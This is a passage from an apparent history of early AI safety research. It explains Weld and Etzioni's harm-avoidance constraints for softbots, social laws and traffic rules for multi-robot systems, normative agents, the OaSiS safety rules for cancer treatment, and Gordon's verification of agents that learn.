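Both definitions measure change from the moment the user gives a command. The agent therefore does not have to clean up after other people, but it also does not have to finish its own cleanup from earlier commands. Suppose the softbot cannot recompress a file because the compression program has stopped working. The file is already uncompressed when the user gives the next command, so the softbot has no duty to compress it, even if the program is working again. Later methods for limiting side effects also have to choose a starting point for comparison.

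### The violation test and the four repairs

To find plans that meet the definitions, Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan piece by piece, choosing actions that achieve the goal or make other actions possible. They inserted a test that runs just before the planner adds an action. The test compares each effect $E$ of the action with each constraint $C$ and works out the conditions under which $E$ would violate $C$.

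Take the constraint $P \vee Q$, which is true if at least one of $P$ and $Q$ is true. An action that makes $P$ false endangers it only if $Q$ is false too, so

$$\mathrm{violation}(\neg P,\; P \vee Q) = \neg Q.$$

If the constraint were $P$ alone, the test would return "true", since the effect would always break the constraint. If the effect were unrelated to $P$ or $Q$, the test would return "false" and the planner could add the action. After any result other than "false", the planner must make one of four repairs.

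| Repair | When the planner can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect $E$ was already true at the start | Adds the action as it is |
| Confront | The effect is conditional: if $S$, then $E$ | Adds the action, with the new subgoal that $S$ be false when it runs |
| Evade | The test returned a condition $R$ that the planner can make false | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that ensures $R$ is false afterwards |
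| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the subgoal |

Confronting prevents the action from having its harmful effect. For example, a command that empties the computer's trash folder destroys paper.tex if the file is in the folder, so the planner can use the command if it first moves paper.tex somewhere else. Evading satisfies the constraint by making sure that one of its alternatives holds. This is impossible if the constraint has no alternatives, because the test then returns "true", which no action can make false.

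### Deleting paper.tex

Weld and Etzioni's constraint for the disk-space case protects files that are not on tape. With $\mathit{file}(f)$ for "f exists as a file on the disk" and $\mathit{tape}(f)$ for "f has been written to tape", it reads

$$\text{dont-disturb}\bigl(\mathit{tape}(f) \vee \mathit{file}(f)\bigr).$$

The user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90%. Suppose that use is at 91% and that paper.tex, which nobody has backed up, takes up 2% of the disk. The planner considers the UNIX command rm paper.tex, which deletes the file. The command's effect is $\neg\mathit{file}(\text{paper.tex})$, and the test returns $\neg\mathit{tape}(\text{paper.tex})$, which means that the deletion violates the constraint if the file is not on tape. Since paper.tex is not on tape, the planner has to repair the plan.

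The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. That leaves evasion and refusal. To evade, the planner needs $\mathit{tape}(\text{paper.tex})$ to be true after the deletion. Deleting a file from disk does not change what is on tape, so it is enough for the file to be on tape beforehand. The planner adds this as a subgoal, finds that an archiving command achieves it, and produces the plan "archive paper.tex, then delete it". If the computer had no tape drive, the planner would have to refuse the deletion and look for space elsewhere.

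If the user had written dont-disturb($\mathit{file}(f)$) instead, the test would have returned "true" and the softbot could never have deleted a file that existed when it started, even if it had been backed up. The paper's wording is more useful, but it still covers every file. A softbot would have to archive even a worthless temporary file before deleting it, unless the user added a third alternative to exempt such files.

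The worked example also shows a flaw in the first repair as Weld and Etzioni state it. Suppose the user wants disk use below 90% and a blank tape in the drive, and the tape starts out blank. Archiving paper.tex spoils the blank tape, so the planner considers erasing it at the end. The erasure has the effect $\neg\mathit{tape}(\text{paper.tex})$, and since the file is no longer on the disk, the test reports a threat. But paper.tex was not on tape at the start, so the effect was already true then and the planner may disavow it.

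| State | On disk | On tape | Constraint holds for paper.tex | Disk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | yes | 91% |
| After archiving | yes | yes | yes | 91% |
| After deleting | no | yes | yes | 89% |
| After erasing the tape | no | no | no | 89% |

The plan reaches both parts of the goal, and every action passes the stated procedure, but the user loses the paper. The definition of dont-disturb rules the plan out, because the constraint was true for paper.tex at the start and is false in the last row. The error is therefore in the repair, and it is easy to correct. The planner should check whether the constraint was already false for that file at the start, instead of whether the effect was already true. For a constraint with only one condition, such as the one on Gore's files, the two checks give the same result. Weld and Etzioni use the correct check for restore.

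### The cost of checking

Each test takes the planner $O(ec)$ time, which means the time grows at most in proportion to the number of separate facts the action changes, $e$, multiplied by the number of conditions in the constraint, $c$. Deleting paper.tex changes one fact and the tape constraint has two conditions, so two comparisons are enough. Checking an action with ten effects against fifty constraints of three conditions each takes about 1,500 comparisons.

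Most of the repairs also take little time to compute. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition $S$. Evading takes as long as working backwards through the action to find out what must be true before it.

When the planner has not yet chosen the object of an action, so that the plan contains only "delete some file", the test may report a wider range of conditions than would really cause a violation. Weld and Etzioni accepted this because the imprecision may cause the planner to miss a safe plan but does not cause it to accept an unsafe one. They believed that an exact test would take exponential time in the worst case.

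Etzioni and Weld's claim that an agent can detect potential harm in polynomial time applies only to the test for harm. They could not estimate how long it would take to find a safe plan. Refusals may speed up the planner by leaving it fewer options to explore. But if the short plans are all unsafe, the planner may have to search much deeper for a long one, or may never stop. The paper contains no measurements, and their companion article on the softbot calls the safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

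### Cleaning up afterwards

Weld and Etzioni handled restore constraints in two phases. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then checks the effects of the plan's actions against the restore constraints. If an effect endangers an instance of a constraint that was true at the start, the planner adds a new goal to restore that instance. An action that affects many objects at once, such as a command that uncompresses a whole folder, produces a separate cleanup goal for each file that had been compressed.

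In their mail example, the first phase yields a plan to uncompress the old files and search them for a message. The second phase adds a command to compress each file again. Cleaning can make a new mess, so the planner also has to test the actions it adds in the second phase. If wiping a kitchen counter would drop crumbs on a clean floor, for example, it can plan to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs. If it runs out of ways to achieve one cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

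The method fails if the first phase picks an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have made none. For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach an office by a path or across a lawn covered in fresh snow, with a restore constraint on the unmarked snow. Because the first phase ignores the constraint, the robot may choose the lawn. Nothing can then remove the tracks, so the second phase gives up on the cleanup goal, even though the path would have left no tracks. The planner could revise its first choice, but Weld and Etzioni warned that this might mean searching through every possible way to achieve the goal.

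A dont-disturb constraint on the snow would keep the robot on the path, but it would also make the robot refuse the delivery if the lawn were the only way in, which the user may not want either. Many ordinary wishes are to avoid something if possible but do it if necessary. The definition of restore comes close to expressing such a wish, but the two-phase method does not reliably satisfy it.

Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem had not arisen in the cases they had looked at. They suggested that this was partly because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, in part because people have provided undo commands and dishwashers. They also conjectured that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing one while working on another. If both hold, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. This is plausible for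 compressed files, but the worst side effects tend to be irreversible, so the argument helps least where a mistake would be most serious. A careful user would have to identify those side effects in advance and rule them out with dont-disturb.

### Knowledge, luck and the user's list

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law. Their method depends on the assumptions of classical planning and on a user who can say what matters.

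Their own softbot did not have the complete information that classical planning assumes. Etzioni and Weld write that its knowledge of people on the internet was "bound to be radically incomplete", so it had to look up all the Mitchells before it could be sure that there was only one. When information is incomplete, the definition of dont-disturb has a flaw, because the softbot has fewer duties the less it knows. If it has not checked whether letter.txt is protected, then $\mathit{protected}(\text{letter.txt})$ does not follow from $W_0$, the condition on the left of the definition is not met, and the softbot may make the letter public.

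One could reverse the burden of proof, so that the agent may make $C\theta$ false only if it knows that $C\theta$ was already false. This is equivalent to the original rule when the agent has complete knowledge. Otherwise, the softbot has to check the file or leave it alone, which is safer but may require a lot of checking. The softbot's designers already had it weigh the effort of finding information against the nuisance of asking the user, so some version of this seems feasible, but they did not combine that weighing with the constraints.

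The assumption that actions always have their expected effects is a problem even for the archived paper. If one tape write in a hundred fails without warning, a softbot that archives and deletes 200 files will lose about two of them. The plan counted as safe only because the model assumed that archiving always works. If the model included these failures, no plan to archive and delete a file could guarantee that the constraint was met, and the softbot would have to refuse. The sensible remedy is to read the tape back before deleting anything, but the softbot's next step would then depend on what it found, and the definitions cover only fixed sequences of actions with predictable results.

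The planner also depends on accurate descriptions of its actions. Weld and Etzioni required each description to list every fact that the action changes, because their language had no general laws from which the agent could infer other effects. Suppose the description of editing a file omits the fact that the edit makes the copy on tape out of date. After the softbot edits paper.tex, its model still lists the file as backed up. The test finds no threat, and the softbot deletes the only copy of the new version.

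Weld and Etzioni provided two general forms of constraint but left the user to supply the content. This avoids the trouble Clarke had found with words such as "harm" and "human", because a planner can check whether a named file exists without any judgement. But it also gives up most of what the First Law was supposed to achieve, since dont-disturb protects only what someone has written down, while Asimov's law covers injuries that nobody thought to mention. The owner of the pothole robot would need to have foreseen tar and oil on the road, and the softbot's user has to choose the right facts to protect. The tape constraint, for example, requires paper.tex to exist but does not cover its contents, so a softbot could empty the file, freeing almost as much space as deleting it would, and still satisfy the constraint.

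Someone still has to distinguish the changes that matter from those that do not, because protecting everything is not a workable substitute for a list. With dont-disturb constraints on every fact and its opposite, the agent could not change anything. Restore constraints on every fact and its opposite would come closer to what people want, which is for the agent to do its job and leave the rest as it was. But the agent would then try to undo every change that the goal did not logically entail, including harmless and welcome ones. The pothole robot, for example, would have a cleanup goal to get back the tar it had put in the hole.

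### Other agents, inaction and trade-offs

The assumption that nothing but the agent changes the world is probably the hardest to give up, because other parts of the proposal depend on it. Suppose two softbots with the tape constraint share a computer, and paper.tex is on both disk and tape. One softbot needs disk space, finds the file on tape, and plans to delete the disk copy. The other needs a blank tape, finds the file on disk, and plans to erase the tape. Each plan is safe on its own, but together they destroy the paper, much as Clarke's two robots poison the milk. Neither planner can detect this, since each plans as if it were the only agent.

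The fourth question, about preventing people from harming themselves, also concerns changes the agent does not cause. Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevents such harm, and found a primitive form of vigilance in programs that prompt the user to confirm that she really wants to delete all her files. They considered adding an argument to each constraint specifying whose actions it covers. With "self", the constraint would work as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to stop him from violating the constraint, and with "everyone", it would do the same for all other agents.

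They saw several difficulties with this. The agent does not know other people's goals, so it might undo something Sam had done on purpose, and it cannot easily tell when Sam has finished and it can start tidying. They expected users to find a vigilant agent "extremely annoying". An agent without complete information might also refuse useful work in order to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. In the companion article, Etzioni and Weld still included vigilance among the qualities they wanted in a softbot, but they had no method for dealing with these objections.

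The same list included thrift, which neither of the two constraints covers, because some goals use up resources that nobody can restore, such as the eggs in an omelette. Weld and Etzioni suggested marking valuable resources with a third constraint, min-consume, so that the agent would use as little of them as possible. But the agent may have to examine every plan to find the thriftiest one, and Weld and Etzioni had avoided utility functions for the same reason.

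Weld and Etzioni left open the question of trade-offs, but under their assumptions it hardly arises for safety, because the agent can always do nothing. If nothing else changes the world, an idle agent breaks no dont-disturb constraint, and the worst outcome is that the user's order goes undone. In a changing world, doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a disk might fill up as mail arrives, until the mail program starts to overwrite old messages. The softbot can save the messages only by deleting files that it cannot back up. Either way, something the user wanted to protect is lost, and the dont-disturb constraints give the softbot no basis for choosing, because they all have the same rank.

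None of the four repairs helps with such a choice. Asking the user would be an obvious fifth repair, and the softbot already asked users to clarify vague requests, but Weld and Etzioni did not include it in their procedure. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe later responded to the call to arms with an agent that could hand decisions back to a person.

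## Social laws, norms and safety rules for reasoning agents, 1989 to 2000

Weld and Etzioni's constraints could not stop two softbots from jointly destroying a file. Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz, computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had already begun working on this kind of problem in 1989. They proposed fixing rules for a whole group of agents in advance, so that each agent could plan alone and still rely on how the others would behave. Around 1999, other researchers proposed agents that could decide to break a rule. Meanwhile, a British cancer charity was developing a program that used general safety rules to check doctors' changes to a treatment.

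### From joint plans to social laws

In *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model*, Tennenholtz and Moses (1989) first asked whether a group of agents can find one plan that achieves everybody's goals. In their example, Alice, Bob and Chris share a boat that needs at least two rowers and holds four people. Alice and Bob want to go to place X, and Chris wants to go to Y. The three can row to Y and drop Chris off, and then Alice and Bob can row on to X. But if Alice breaks a hand after Chris has left, Bob can't row on alone. With a fourth passenger bound for X, the group could cope with one such failure. Tennenholtz and Moses proved that deciding whether a joint plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems thought to be even harder than the NP-complete ones discussed below. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when the plan must allow for failures.

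*Artificial Social Systems*, a paper by Moses and Tennenholtz that grew out of a 1990 technical report, proposed coordinating agents through *social laws*. A social law is a rule fixed in advance that restricts the actions of every agent in a group so that all can reach their goals. It offers a middle course between central control and independent planning. In a warehouse where fifty robots keep receiving new orders, a joint plan is unsuitable because it requires everybody's goals at the outset. A central controller could direct all the robots, but the communication and computing required grow quickly with the number of robots, and everything depends on the controller working. If the robots instead plan independently and negotiate whenever they clash, they may spend much of their time negotiating.

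They called the main difficulty the golden mean problem. In the earlier example, a law against all deletions would keep the paper safe, but neither softbot could do its job. A law against erasing tapes is better, because the first softbot can delete the disk copy once it has found the file on tape, and the second can ask for a new tape.

### What makes a law useful

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, gave a formal definition. A constraint is a pair $(a,\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ describes the states in which the law forbids action $a$. A social law $\sigma$ is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. $T(s,a,\sigma)$ is the set of states an agent may end up in if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while everyone obeys $\sigma$. There may be several such states because the result also depends on what the other agents do. If the law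 forbids $a$ in $s$, the set is empty. If $\sigma'$ is at least as strict as $\sigma$, then

$$T(s,a,\sigma') \subseteq T(s,a,\sigma),$$

so tightening the law can remove possible outcomes but never add any.

A legal plan $\pi$ assigns to each state an action that the law permits there. An execution of the plan is a sequence of states in which each $s_{i+1}$ belongs to $T(s_i,\pi(s_i),\sigma)$. The designer chooses a set $F$ of focal states, which agents may start from or want to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $F$, there is a legal plan whose executions from $s_1$ all pass through $s_2$.

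For example, two cleaning robots might share a hall that is wide enough for both, with the store room and the kitchen as the focal states. Without a law, a robot driving along the right-hand side may collide with the other robot coming towards it, so no plan guarantees arrival. A law to keep right rules out the collision, so driving down the right-hand side always works. Closing the hall would also prevent collisions, but that law would not be useful if the hall were the only way between the rooms. The usefulness requirement is stronger than Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, which an agent can always satisfy by doing nothing.

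Moses and Tennenholtz's more general model also allows for duties. In each situation, an agent has a set of actions it can physically perform and a smaller, non-empty set of legal ones. If "do nothing" is not in the legal set, the agent has to act, so a law can require a robot to put out a fire. They also required the legal set to be the same in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent therefore always knows what it may do, but the law may have to be less precise. For instance, if a cleaning robot cannot sense water, the law must either allow it to cross both wet and dry floors or forbid it to cross either.

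Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. A designer can check a proposed law and its plans fairly quickly, but no known method of finding a useful law stays fast as the system grows. Their proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which the task is to choose truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z". They turn each clause into a state that the agent has to get past. For this clause, the agent must perform the action $x$, $y$ or not-$z$, and each of these works only if the law forbids the opposite action. A law that lets the agent through every state therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

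They also found easier cases. When there are $n$ states and only about $\log n$ transitions can change any one state, the problem is tractable if the number of focal states is fixed, each plan visits the same states every time, and plans take no more than about $\log n/\log\log n$ steps. Without any one of these three conditions, it is NP-complete. The problem is also tractable for an agent made of a few nearly independent parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, if only a few laws affect each part.

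Moses and Tennenholtz, who had proved a similar result for their own model, found it fairly encouraging because the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work, and can use trial and error. Agents that run into a conflict while working have far less time and computing power.

### Traffic rules on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the laws by hand for their main example, in which $m$ robots move on a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The grid could represent the aisles of a warehouse. A robot uses one unit of time and one of energy to move to a neighbouring cell, or $c > 1$ units of each if it has been standing still. The robots receive new destinations at random times, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell.

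Traffic Law 1 is for robots with no sensors. They all have to keep moving around one fixed loop, which runs up the right-hand column and then snakes back down through all the remaining cells. Because they advance together, robots that start in different cells never meet. Every robot on an $n$ by $n$ grid reaches its goal in at most about $n^2$ steps, but it can't take a shorter route. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a robot whose goal is the cell directly behind it has to make 999,999 moves.

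Traffic Law 2 requires robots that can detect others in adjacent cells, and its guarantees hold when the number of robots is small compared with $n$. It lays a network of one-way roads over the grid, with alternate roads running in opposite directions, and divides the rest into blocks of $2m$ by $2m$ cells. At a junction, the robot that arrives first has priority, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column does. A robot may turn at most $k$ times, where $k$ is a small fixed number, before it leaves the roads to enter a block.

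Inside the block, the robot drives along the lowest row. When it reaches the end or finds another robot in front of it, it waits $2n+ckm$ units of time, then finishes the row if it has not already. From there it takes a shortest route through its destination to a fixed point $4m-2$ cells away. Each step brings the robot exactly one cell closer to that point, so two robots that set off at different times are always at different distances from the point and cannot be in the same cell.

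Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. A robot that would need time $t$ if it were alone can reach its goal in

$$t+2n+o(n),$$

where $o(n)$ stands for terms that become negligible compared with $n$ on large grids. It uses only $t+o(t)$ units of energy, provided that $m$ is small compared with $t$, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. Ignoring the smaller terms, a trip of 1,000 cells on the 1,000-by-1,000 grid takes up to 3,000 units of time. A trip of 10 cells may take 2,010, about 200 times as long as it would for a robot on its own. The law is therefore good for saving energy on long journeys and very slow for short ones.

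Other versions make different compromises:

| Law | Sensors | Time to reach a goal | Trip of 1,000 cells, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one loop through every cell | None | About $n^2$ at most | Up to 1,000,000 |
| 2: roads and blocks | Adjacent cells | $t+2n+o(n)$ | About 3,000 |
| 3: the same without the long wait | Adjacent cells | About $ct$ | About 1,500 if $c=1.5$ |
| 5: whole grid as one block | None | $4n$ | Up to 4,000 |

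Traffic Law 5 works even if the number of robots grows in proportion to $n$. Each robot crosses the grid from near the bottom right corner to the top left, choosing among the shortest routes, and returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. This is far faster than the first law and needs no better equipment, although a robot with several errands may have to go around several times. (Traffic Law 4 adds separate lanes for different speeds.)

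The designer writes these laws but nobody enforces them, and Shoham and Tennenholtz's proofs depend on the assumption that every programmer will build robots that obey. If a robot breaks down on the loop of Traffic Law 1, the next one will drive into it, because it cannot see and is not allowed to stop. Under Traffic Law 2, the robots behind would notice the obstacle and stop, but on a one-way road they would have to queue until someone removed it. Tennenholtz and Moses had allowed for breakdowns in 1989, but Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what effect disobedient agents would have.

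Moses and Tennenholtz accepted that a designer cannot anticipate every scenario, and they wanted a social system to include procedures, such as negotiation, for conflicts that the laws fail to prevent. Their logic for reasoning about social laws is less help in such cases. It defines an agent's social beliefs as what the agent can conclude by assuming that everybody has obeyed the laws so far, provided that it does not know this to be false. An agent that knows someone has broken a law therefore has no social beliefs to plan with.

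*Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposed choosing useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, so that an agent whose abilities or goals change has the most room to adapt without interfering with others. Tennenholtz (1998) also questioned the assumption that agents would obey, because agents built by different designers might have reason to regard some laws as irrational.

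### Norms that an agent can break

A social law rules out some actions before the agent begins to reason. In *Deliberative Normative Agents* (2000), Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues instead proposed agents that represent norms explicitly, take them into account when deciding what to do, and can knowingly violate them.

The case for letting agents violate norms is strongest in situations the designer did not foresee. If a robot breaks down on the right-hand side of a hall, a second robot that can only consider legal actions will wait behind it indefinitely. A robot that can reason about the keep-right norm may work out that its purpose is to prevent collisions, check that the other side is empty, and drive around. It can also allow for the chance that other robots will do the same, which an agent that treats violations as impossible has no reason to do.

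The argument against allowing exceptions is that the other robots lose their guarantee that everyone will keep right. Suppose there are 100 robots, and at any moment each has an independent one in 100 chance of deciding that its circumstances justify an exception. The chance that at least one of them is breaking the rule is then about 63%. No robot can rule out a head-on collision, so the law to keep right is no longer useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense. A robot's judgement may also be poor. If it overestimates the urgency of its errand, it will make exceptions at the wrong times.

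The right policy depends on the rule. Designers have good reason to make an action impossible if they can describe it exactly and a single violation can do irreversible harm. But most rules are only rough guides to what people want, and a ban based on one will sooner or later block something sensible. If violations are allowed, the agent decides what to do in cases the designer didn't foresee, and someone else has to detect and correct its bad decisions. The subject attracted enough interest for AISB, a British artificial intelligence society, to hold a symposium on it in 2005, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

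Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996), in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*, pointed out that doctors do not need to follow some medical guidelines strictly. In a clinical trial, however, departing from the protocol may endanger patients or make the statistical results worthless.

### Safety rules in cancer treatment

In the early 1990s John Fox, a cognitive scientist at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). It aimed to produce a general design for agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans in hazardous settings, with medicine as the test case. One of its products was OaSiS, a program that recommended treatments to doctors running cancer trials. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) explains why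 doctors might want help. A clinic could have as many as 40 trial protocols in use, each 30 to 50 pages long, and there was often little difference between an effective dose of a drug and a life-threatening one.

Hammond and colleagues studied written protocols, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and wrote general safety rules that mention no particular drug. One rule adds a protective action. With $A$ and $B$ for actions and $E$ for an effect, it amounts to

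$$\begin{aligned}&\text{necessary}(A)\wedge\text{causes}(A,E)\wedge\text{hazardous}(E)\\&\wedge\ \text{helps-avoid}(B,E)\wedge\text{compatible}(B)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{perform } B.\end{aligned}$$

For example, methotrexate, a cancer drug, suppresses the bone marrow, so the rule calls for folinic acid to reduce the damage. Another rule forbids actions that make a known hazard worse:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{necessary}(A)\wedge\text{causes}(A,E)\wedge\text{hazardous}(E)\\&\wedge\ \text{worsens}(B,E)\wedge\text{has-safer-alternative}(B)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{do not perform } B \text{ during } A.\end{aligned}$$

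OaSiS applied the second rule when a doctor changed its recommendation. It handled the agreed treatment plan as a database and the rule as an integrity constraint, a condition that every change to the database must meet. Suppose the plan includes the cancer drug cisplatin and the doctor adds the antibiotic gentamicin to treat an infection. Both drugs can damage the kidneys, so if another antibiotic would work, the change violates the constraint and the doctor should get a safer suggestion. OaSiS also checked in this way for drugs that weaken an essential treatment, as aspirin does with a form of interferon.

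If there is no safer antibiotic, the last condition is false and the rule does not apply. That is sensible, because an untreated infection can kill a cancer patient, but it also means the doctor gets no warning from the rule before combining two drugs that can harm the kidneys.

This first version also could not express time, although the advice about cisplatin extends to the period immediately after the drug is given. Hammond and colleagues were therefore experimenting with a richer logic that could describe an action as safe, authorised, obligatory or preferable to another, and state when it took place. They had not worked out how to handle protocols that forbid making a change for a particular reason but do not forbid the change itself. Under one protocol, for instance, high bilirubin in the blood was not an acceptable reason for doctors to lower the dose of the drug etoposide. To check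 compliance, the program would need the doctor's reason for lowering the dose.

General rules save some of the work that Weld and Etzioni left to the user. Once someone records that a new antibiotic harms the kidneys, the rule covers it in every plan that includes cisplatin. But if nobody has recorded this, the rule's condition about worsening the hazard is not met, and the program accepts the change. In an unforeseen case, the patient depends on the doctor, who may be relying on the program to catch mistakes.

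Hammond and colleagues wrote before the first field evaluation of OaSiS, so they had no results to report. Fox and Subrata Das, who had worked on the logic, later wrote *Safe and sound* (2000), a book on artificial intelligence in hazardous applications. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a later interview with MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Fox said that he had since tested the book's ideas by building and deploying many clinical systems. He called the technology clinically successful but gave no trial figures. A trial could show whether the safety rules had prevented any harm only if it compared the system with and without them.

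Fox was disappointed that companies selling tools based on the research concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and he found that "safety always takes a back seat". He had assumed that AI researchers would accept a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers, but came to think that the industry would probably need similar regulation. He expected the methods to reduce errors in specialised systems, in situations that the designers could anticipate, but saw no convincing reason to think that the methods could guarantee the safety of a system with general intelligence.

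## Checking an agent again after it learns, 1998 to 2000

Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington who later published as Diana Spears, assumed that designers would always miss some situations, so an agent should be able to change its own plan when it met one. However, a proof that the original plan is safe does not cover the new one, even if the agent has altered only a single transition. The agent could verify the new plan from scratch, but it may have to act long before the check finishes.

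Gordon illustrated the danger with an accident from 1991. New York's electricity companies were short of power, and AT&T tried to help by connecting its generators to the local grid. By her account, this overloaded the supply and cut off AT&T's own power, and the failure of its regional network spread until air travel stopped across the country. People had made that change, but she expected software agents to make such changes in future.

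Gordon (1998), in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*, introduced the idea of learning steps that can never break a property the plan already has. That conference paper included results for agents that run for a limited time. Her longer paper of 2000 covered agents that run indefinitely and gave fast ways to check the learning steps that might break a property. She presented it as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Asimov's First Law was too general to implement, so she replaced it with properties a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file". *APT Agents* (Gordon, 2001) summarises the same scheme. APT stands for adaptive, predictable and timely.

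### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a planetary mission with three agents. A far rover, F, collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, I, which takes them to the lander, L. The lander also transmits data to Earth. At every step, each agent picks an action that its current state permits, then observes what the others did. The three actions together determine its next state. F starts in COLLECTING and I in RECEIVING, while L may start in any of its three states.

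| Agent and state | Permitted actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| F, COLLECTING | F-collect, F-deliver | Stays if F collects while I delivers; otherwise DELIVERING |
| F, DELIVERING | F-deliver | COLLECTING if I delivers; otherwise stays |
| I, RECEIVING | I-receive | DELIVERING if F delivers and L transmits; otherwise stays |
| I, DELIVERING | I-deliver | Stays if L transmits; otherwise RECEIVING |
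| L, TRANSMITTING | L-transmit, L-pause | If I receives, RECEIVING after L-transmit and PAUSING after L-pause; if I delivers, stays |
| L, PAUSING | L-pause | RECEIVING if I receives; TRANSMITTING if I delivers |
| L, RECEIVING | L-receive | TRANSMITTING if I receives; stays if I delivers |

These plans are much simpler than those of a real mission, but it is already hard to see how the three agents will behave together. To find out, one combines their automata into a single plan. Each of its states lists one state per agent, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, and each joint action lists one action per agent. Write $M_F(f,f')$ for the condition under which F moves from state $f$ to $f'$, and similarly for I and L. The combined plan moves from one joint state to another when all three conditions hold:

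$$M\bigl((f,i,l),(f',i',l')\bigr) = M_F(f,f') \wedge M_I(i,i') \wedge M_L(l,l').$$

Suppose agents F, I and L are in (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), in that order. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, they all move at once to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING).

Gordon wanted the combined plan to have two properties:

$$P_1 = \Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver} \wedge \text{L-transmit}), \qquad P_2 = \Box\,(\text{F-deliver} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{L-receive}).$$

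The symbol $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later step". $P_1$ is an *invariance property*, which forbids a joint action at every step. Here it forbids rover I from delivering new data while the lander is still sending old data to Earth. $P_2$ is a *response property*, which requires one action, the trigger, to lead eventually to another, the response. Here, if F delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

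For $P_1$, a search from the three possible starting states reaches only seven of the twelve joint states. Rover I delivers in just one of them, (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING), where the lander can only receive, so $P_1$ holds.

Checking $P_2$ takes more work because no single step can violate it. A violation is an endless sequence of steps in which F delivers and the lander never receives afterwards. Since the plan has finitely many states, any endless sequence eventually loops. The checker adds a small automaton for the opposite of $P_2$, which enters a "bad" state when F delivers and stays there until the lander receives. It combines this automaton with the agents' plans, as if it were a fourth agent, and looks for a loop that keeps returning to the bad state. No such loop exists because the lander never goes more than two steps without receiving. Gordon's model checker confirmed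 both properties.

### The cycle of change and checking

A person can write the first plans, or an evolutionary algorithm can evolve them in simulation by making random changes and keeping the variants that perform best. Before deployment, a model checker tests the plans, and someone repairs any that fail. After deployment, an agent that meets a new situation makes a small change to its plan and checks the result. If the plan passes, the agent uses it. Otherwise, the agent tries a different change or uses the model checker's counterexample to repair the plan, then checks again.

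A team of agents can divide the work of changing and checking plans in two ways, and the choice affects which changes are safe. The agents can share a single combined plan, which the agent with the most computing power, such as the lander, changes and checks before sending the others a copy. Or each agent can keep its own plan, and the agents can take turns changing their plans while the most powerful agent combines the plans and checks them.

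### Changes that need no new check

Each transition in a plan has a condition, which is the set of joint actions that cause the agent to take that transition. Gordon built her learning operators from four basic changes: removing a transition, adding one, and narrowing or widening a transition's condition. Larger operators move joint actions from one transition to another that leaves the same state.

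Her first two theorems concern the basic changes. Write $\mathcal{L}(S)$ for the set of all endless sequences of joint actions that a plan $S$ allows. The plan has property $P$, written $S \models P$, if every sequence in the set has it. Adding a transition or widening a condition can only enlarge the set, so removing or narrowing can only shrink it. If $S'$ is the plan after a removal or a narrowing, then

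$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S), \quad\text{so}\quad S \models P \;\Rightarrow\; S' \models P.$$

In this case, the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes L-transmit from its plan. Deleting an action only removes some transitions and narrows others, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ must still hold and need no rechecking. F's delivery is not left without a response, although the deletion might seem to threaten a response property by cutting the path from a trigger to its response. Any sequence that needed the missing transition is no longer possible, and the remaining sequences all passed the original check.

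The mission can fail even when both properties still hold. Rover I moves to DELIVERING only when it sees the lander transmit, so after the deletion it stays in RECEIVING forever and no samples reach the lander. $P_2$ still holds because the lander still executes L-receive at every third step. A deletion can even leave a plan that allows no endless sequence, and such a plan satisfies every property trivially. Gordon noted that the learner has to test for this separately and said she was developing efficient ways to do so.

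For the larger operators, whether a property is preserved depends on its type. Gordon's third theorem is that an operator is certain to preserve invariance properties if and only if it cannot make any new state or joint action reachable. If every joint action in the new plan was already reachable in the old one, the original check covered them all. Moving a condition to an existing transition meets this requirement, and so does the operator she called "stay", which keeps the agent in its current state under conditions that used to move it to another state.

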